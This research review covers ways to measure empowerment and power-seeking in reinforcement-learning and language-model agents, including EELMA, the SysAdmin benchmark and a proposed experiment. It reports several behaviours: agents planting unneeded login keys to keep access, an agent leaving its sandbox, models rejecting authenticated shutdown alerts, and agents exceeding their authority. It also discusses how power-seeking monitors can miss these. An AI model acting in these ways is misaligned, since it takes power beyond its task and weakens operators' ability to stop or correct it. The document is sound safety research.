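Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, explain why estimates from samples work badly in complicated worlds. Without assumptions about the probabilities, guaranteeing a high lower bound on mutual information takes exponentially many samples, so the obvious response is to make some assumptions.

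Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, assume that the agent's actions and the noise are both small. They first work out where the system would go if the agent did nothing. Close to that path, doubling a small action approximately doubles its effect, so a matrix can describe how the whole action sequence changes the final state. If the noise is also Gaussian, a standard formula gives the capacity:

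C = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), where the σᵢ add up to P

Each i is a separate direction in which the agent can push the system. The gain ρᵢ is how strongly the effect of a push in direction i stands out from the noise, P is the total power available for control, and σᵢ is the share of P that goes in direction i.

A procedure called *water-filling* finds the best shares. It puts power into the clearest direction first and adds another only when P is large enough. Suppose two directions have gains of 4 and 1. With P = 0.5, all the power goes into the clearer direction and the capacity is 0.79 bits. With P = 1, the shares are 0.875 and 0.125, and the capacity is 1.17 bits.

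This takes far less computation than listing action sequences, and a controller using this method balanced an upside-down pendulum without any reward for doing so. When the equations of the system are unknown, *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) trains a neural network to learn the matrix from samples. If the assumptions hold and the matrix is correct, the result is the exact open-loop capacity rather than a bound.

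If the estimator's assumptions don't hold, the estimate can be too high or too low. A cart one centimetre from a wall looks as free to move as one in the middle of the room, so its estimate is too high. If a robot's finger rests on a stiff light switch, its estimate is too low, because a tiny push does nothing but a firm push would turn on the light.

The usual method is also limited because it measures everything from inaction. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) notes that this method fixes the average action at zero and changes only the variation around it. Small turns of the steering wheel, for example, do nothing while a car is parked, but they determine where it ends up once it is moving. The paper's method lets the average action change as well.

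It is hard to see how to apply any of this to a language-model agent, because its actions often can't be scaled down. For example, typing half of a password doesn't give the agent partial access.

### Skills in place of feedback policies

The decoder and Gaussian methods leave out feedback. Ideally, a researcher would estimate closed-loop capacity by searching over every feedback policy, but even the small windy grid had trillions of three-step policies. Ji and colleagues instead had an agent learn a manageable set of reactive skills.

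In the method called Skills Estimate Empowerment, an agent starts from some state and carries out a randomly chosen skill. A classifier predicts the skill from the states that follow. The agent gets more reward when the prediction is right, so it learns skills that lead to recognisably different states. The average reward from a starting state is the estimate of that state's empowerment. A second policy learns to move to states where the estimate is high.

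In theory, the classifier's estimate is a lower bound on the actual influence of the learned skills, which is itself a lower bound on the influence of the best possible skills. An agent that hasn't yet learned to use a tool therefore gets a low score even in a room full of tools. But Ji and colleagues found that the classifier the theory requires tended to overfit in continuous worlds, so there they trained it on starting points from the middle of runs. The agent's current skill affects which of these states it passes through, so the guarantee no longer applies directly.

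They tested the method in a faster version of Crafter, the survival game in which Lidayan and colleagues studied children and adults. After a billion steps without external rewards, the agent typically unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run. The best earlier result for an agent with only intrinsic motivation was about 5.5. The agent gathered wood and saplings, made tools, and fought or dodged zombies. Early in training it also built a shelter. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

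Ji and colleagues had to decide what the agent should have power over. In Crafter they counted only the contents of its inventory. Otherwise an agent could have gained empowerment from control over its own hunger and health, including the ability to make itself ill. In another test, a four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. The robot walked to the middle of the arena when the outcome included all 42 variables describing the robot and the ball, but walked to the ball when the outcome was only the ball's position.

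These experiments demonstrate intrinsic power-seeking well. An agent trained to increase an estimate of its empowerment does collect resources and protect itself, as researchers had long predicted. However, the designers gave the agents this motive, so the experiments provide little evidence about agents trained for other goals.

### EELMA

Song and colleagues offer the most direct attempt to measure empowerment in language-model agents. Their method, EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), takes records of an agent's observations and actions and estimates

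I(aₜ ; s₊ | sₜ)

averaged over the states that the agent visited. Here aₜ is one action, such as a click, and s₊ is the state at a random later moment. The agent follows its usual policy throughout, and the formula contains no maximum. EELMA therefore measures a form of realised influence, which Song and colleagues call effective empowerment.

EELMA works in four steps.

1. A language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation should get similar lists.
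2. One contrastive network learns to recognise the later observation from the current observation *and* the action.
3. Another learns to recognise it from the current observation alone.
4. The estimate is the average amount by which the first network's score for the real future exceeds the second's.

If knowing the action makes the future easier to recognise, the action carried some information about that future. Song and colleagues correctly describe the contrastive objectives as lower bounds. But EELMA subtracts one lower bound from another, which doesn't give a lower bound, so it can overestimate or underestimate empowerment.

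EELMA's developers compared it with direct counting in two text games where the true states were known, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In the grid, average empowerment was 0.149 bits by EELMA and 0.134 by direct counting. In the puzzle, it was 0.223 bits by EELMA and 0.295 by direct counting. The two methods agreed more closely on how states ranked, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

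The researchers also had a language model rephrase every observation. Direct counting then failed badly, because it treated each new wording as a new state. EELMA's average barely changed on the grid but fell to 0.025 bits on the puzzle. (Simply asking a language model to estimate the empowerment was much worse, with answers 10 to 25 times too high.)

### What EELMA's scores follow

Song and colleagues suggest that empowerment can serve as a proxy for general ability. In the text games, they varied the model, its memory and its instructions, and agents with more empowerment usually earned more reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle. Letting the agent remember its last three steps raised empowerment in the puzzle from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

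The more realistic test used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four sites. They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and reward on three of the sites. They found no clear relationship on the shopping site, where the difficulty was often reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page.

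The reward in these correlations is worth less if the agent takes longer. Plain success can give a different picture, as the figures for the copy of Reddit show:

| Model | Tasks completed | Reward, discounted for time | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest empowerment of the three. It isn't clear how figures like these produce the high correlations. A rank correlation over four models without ties can only be a multiple of 0.2, so the published values must come from some other calculation.

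Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.39. The simpler measures that Song and colleagues tried, such as how evenly an agent spread its visits over different pages, reached at most 0.16. But with 16 points, a correlation at least as strong as 0.39 would arise by chance about one time in seven.

They also tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the customer-service benchmark. For airline bookings, both empowerment and reward rose with model size. This pattern did not hold in the retail part, where error messages raised the smaller models' scores.

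An agent can also score high by getting lost. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen left the test environment in 43 of 106 runs, mostly for the real Reddit. It therefore saw a greater variety of pages and scored fairly high while failing the tasks. A safety evaluator would want to know that an agent had left its sandbox, but couldn't tell from the score alone whether it had left or was working competently inside.

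### Logging in

In the part of the study closest to power-seeking, Song and colleagues changed a shop's administration site so that the agent was no longer logged in automatically and had to find the username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one step did this in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 attempts, and GPT-4o-mini never succeeded.

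Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. True information can't be negative, so the minus sign is an estimation error. Most of the reliable difference came from passwords. The difference for usernames could have been due to chance, partly because the agent typed only 22 invalid ones. The valid entries stood out even though EELMA was given no indication that logging in was important, which is encouraging. Song and colleagues suggest screening an agent's actions this way to find moments when it gains control.

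This is evidence of capability, not of seeking. The agent needed to log in to do its job, and its instructions gave the address of the page with the passwords. Even the least empowering way to complete these tasks includes logging in, so the login alone adds nothing to excess empowerment. Song and colleagues acknowledge that "high empowerment does not necessarily mean that the agent is power-seeking".

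Realised influence also has a problem as an alarm. It gives successful actions lower scores as the agent becomes more competent, when a safety monitor needs to give them higher ones. Suppose an agent gets one attempt at a password and enters the right one with probability p. If success and failure lead to different pages, the exact score for a valid entry is log₂(1/p). At p = 0.5, valid and invalid entries both score 1 bit. At p = 0.9, a valid entry scores 0.15 bits and an invalid one scores 3.32. At p = 1, when the agent never makes a mistake, a valid entry scores zero.

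Varied tasks help somewhat. If the records mix many goals and the estimator isn't given the goal for each record, even a perfectly reliable agent will take different actions on the same page, and those actions will carry information. But the score then depends partly on which tasks the evaluator chose.

The project's original proposal, *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It describes a second phase that would study power-seeking and then train agents to do less of it. The published paper contains the login experiment but not that study.

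### Does reinforcement learning add more than the task needs?

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have measured whether reinforcement learning raises an agent's empowerment beyond what its task requires, though several papers come close in different ways.

Some researchers use empowerment as the training signal. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* found that agents pre-trained on empowerment learned ordinary tasks as well as or better than other agents. This doesn't show whether training on tasks leads agents to seek empowerment.

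*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes POWERplay, a toolset from the company Gladstone AI for measuring the incentive to seek power in reinforcement learning. It uses small grid worlds, including some with several agents. According to the paper, it is an open question whether the most advanced systems represent being shut down as undesirable.

The closest study of a language model is *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. It follows OLMo-3, a seven-billion-parameter model, through three stages of training. The model learns first from example answers, then from pairs in which one answer is better than the other, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The study tests the model at 16 points, using the same 76 tasks and the same AI judge each time.

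| Point in training | Responses showing power-seeking |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The peak at step 200 may be partly luck, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses at that step. The later decline is more convincing because it continues over several checkpoints and the judges agreed on 88% of the final model's responses. Preliminary results for a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model also show a fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

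So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model produce more power-seeking text. But scoring text doesn't show what an agent would do with real access. The effect of training probably also depends on the tasks. Extra permissions don't help a model solve an equation, but they might help it a lot if it runs a company's servers for a month.

### Counting needless acts

Behavioural tests check whether agents in a realistic setting take actions they don't need to take. In *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a language model has to administer a Linux computer. The benchmark defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. This resembles excess empowerment measured against the third baseline, the least empowering way to do the job.

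For example, a model's task might be to make a server accept only logins that use a cryptographic key. If the model also adds its own key to the administrator's account, which the task doesn't require, it can get back in later, and the test counts this as self-preservation.

Each run consists of ten consecutive tasks, with up to 25 turns per task. At every turn, the model gives a command and its reasoning. Azarm and colleagues tested seven models that were current around the start of 2026. They varied whether they threatened to terminate any model that passed fewer than 70% of its tasks, and whether they warned that someone would check for cheating. Each model completed ten runs in each of the four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. Another language model judged the records.

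The judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks. People reviewed them and agreed with 40, or 1.4% of the total. The corrected rates for each model were:

| Model | Tasks with power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

The judge flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, so it can recognise blatant cases. The threat of termination didn't raise the overall rate of power-seeking, which before correction was 1% with the threat alone and 2% with neither the threat nor the warning. Power-seeking was more common in longer tasks, appearing in 8.7% of those that took models 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those they finished within five.

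The low rates are somewhat reassuring, but they depend heavily on what counts as a case. More than half of the confirmed cases came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Azarm and colleagues think some of these were confusion, because the model could see the names of later tasks and started on them without being told to. The judge's instructions also excluded unnecessary use of administrator commands where this was standard practice. People checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed, and the correction assumes that the judge missed no cases, so it can only lower the rates.

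The table omits the study's largest numbers. During some tasks, the researchers sent a security alert, with the correct code, that told the model to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues count this separately, as resistance to changing goals. This is defensible, since the models said they suspected a forged message, and an administrator should be wary of those. But resisting an instruction to stop also fits the benchmark's definition of power-seeking, and including it would completely change the headline result.

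The measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes another test, AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and more often under ordinary work pressure than when someone was trying to trick them. Agents that asked the user first overstepped less. These rates are far higher than SysAdmin's, as expected for tasks modelled on known failures.

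Unlike EELMA, a test of this kind can detect an agent that always takes a key it doesn't need. But it counts acts without measuring how much power each one brings, so adding one login key and copying every password in a company might each count as one violation.

### A study that would link the two

A useful experiment would compare both kinds of score for the same agents, with task success held fixed. Otherwise, ability could explain any relationship between the scores, because capable agents have more influence and may also be better at finding permissions to take.

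Suppose a server runs eight services, and each can be on or off. An agent starts with control of two. Its task requires control of a third, so the least it can finish with is 3 bits of empowerment. Three agents all complete the task:

| What the agent also takes | Excess empowerment at the end (bits) | Needless acts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Permission to read four logs | 0 | 4 |
| One account that controls all eight services | 5 | 1 |

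Counting acts ranks the agent with the logs as worst, while excess empowerment ranks the agent with the powerful account as worst. The second ranking looks better here, though reading the logs could matter if they contained passwords. An experiment would show how often the rankings disagree in practice and which better predicts what an agent does next.

It could work as follows.

1. Build a sandbox like this one, in which the researchers know what every account can change. They can then calculate capacity exactly, without adding the errors of EELMA or any other estimator.
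2. Train copies of one model with reinforcement learning. In one group, extra permissions help with later tasks. In another, they never help. A third group gets an explicit bonus for empowerment, to check that the scores can detect power-seeking when it is certainly there.
3. Save each copy at several points in training, and compare only versions with equal success rates on the same tasks. The tasks should be ones that nearly every version completes. Discarding the failures afterwards would be worse, because each version would then be left with a different mixture of easy and hard tasks.
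4. Calculate excess empowerment for every run, and have judges who don't know the result count the needless acts.
5. Check whether each score predicts behaviour on new tasks, such as whether the agent hands back an account when someone offers it a small reward for doing so.

The horizon has to extend beyond the end of the task. When an agent already has full control of a computer, adding its own login key gives it no more control today, but lets it keep that control if its access would otherwise end tomorrow. A calculation that stopped at the end of the session would miss SysAdmin's clearest example of power-seeking.

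If excess empowerment rose during training only in the group where permissions were useful later, that would suggest instrumental power-seeking. If it also rose where permissions were useless, the agents might have acquired a habit of taking them or might value them for their own sake, and the offer of a reward would help to distinguish these two explanations. If EELMA's score rose with success but was unrelated to needless acts among equally successful agents, it would measure capability and be a poor warning of power-seeking.

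The experiment would have to be large. At SysAdmin's overall rate of 1.4%, collecting 100 cases of power-seeking would take about 7,000 tasks. About 1,150 of its longest tasks would be enough, because their rate is 8.7%, but agents are also most likely to differ in success on those tasks.
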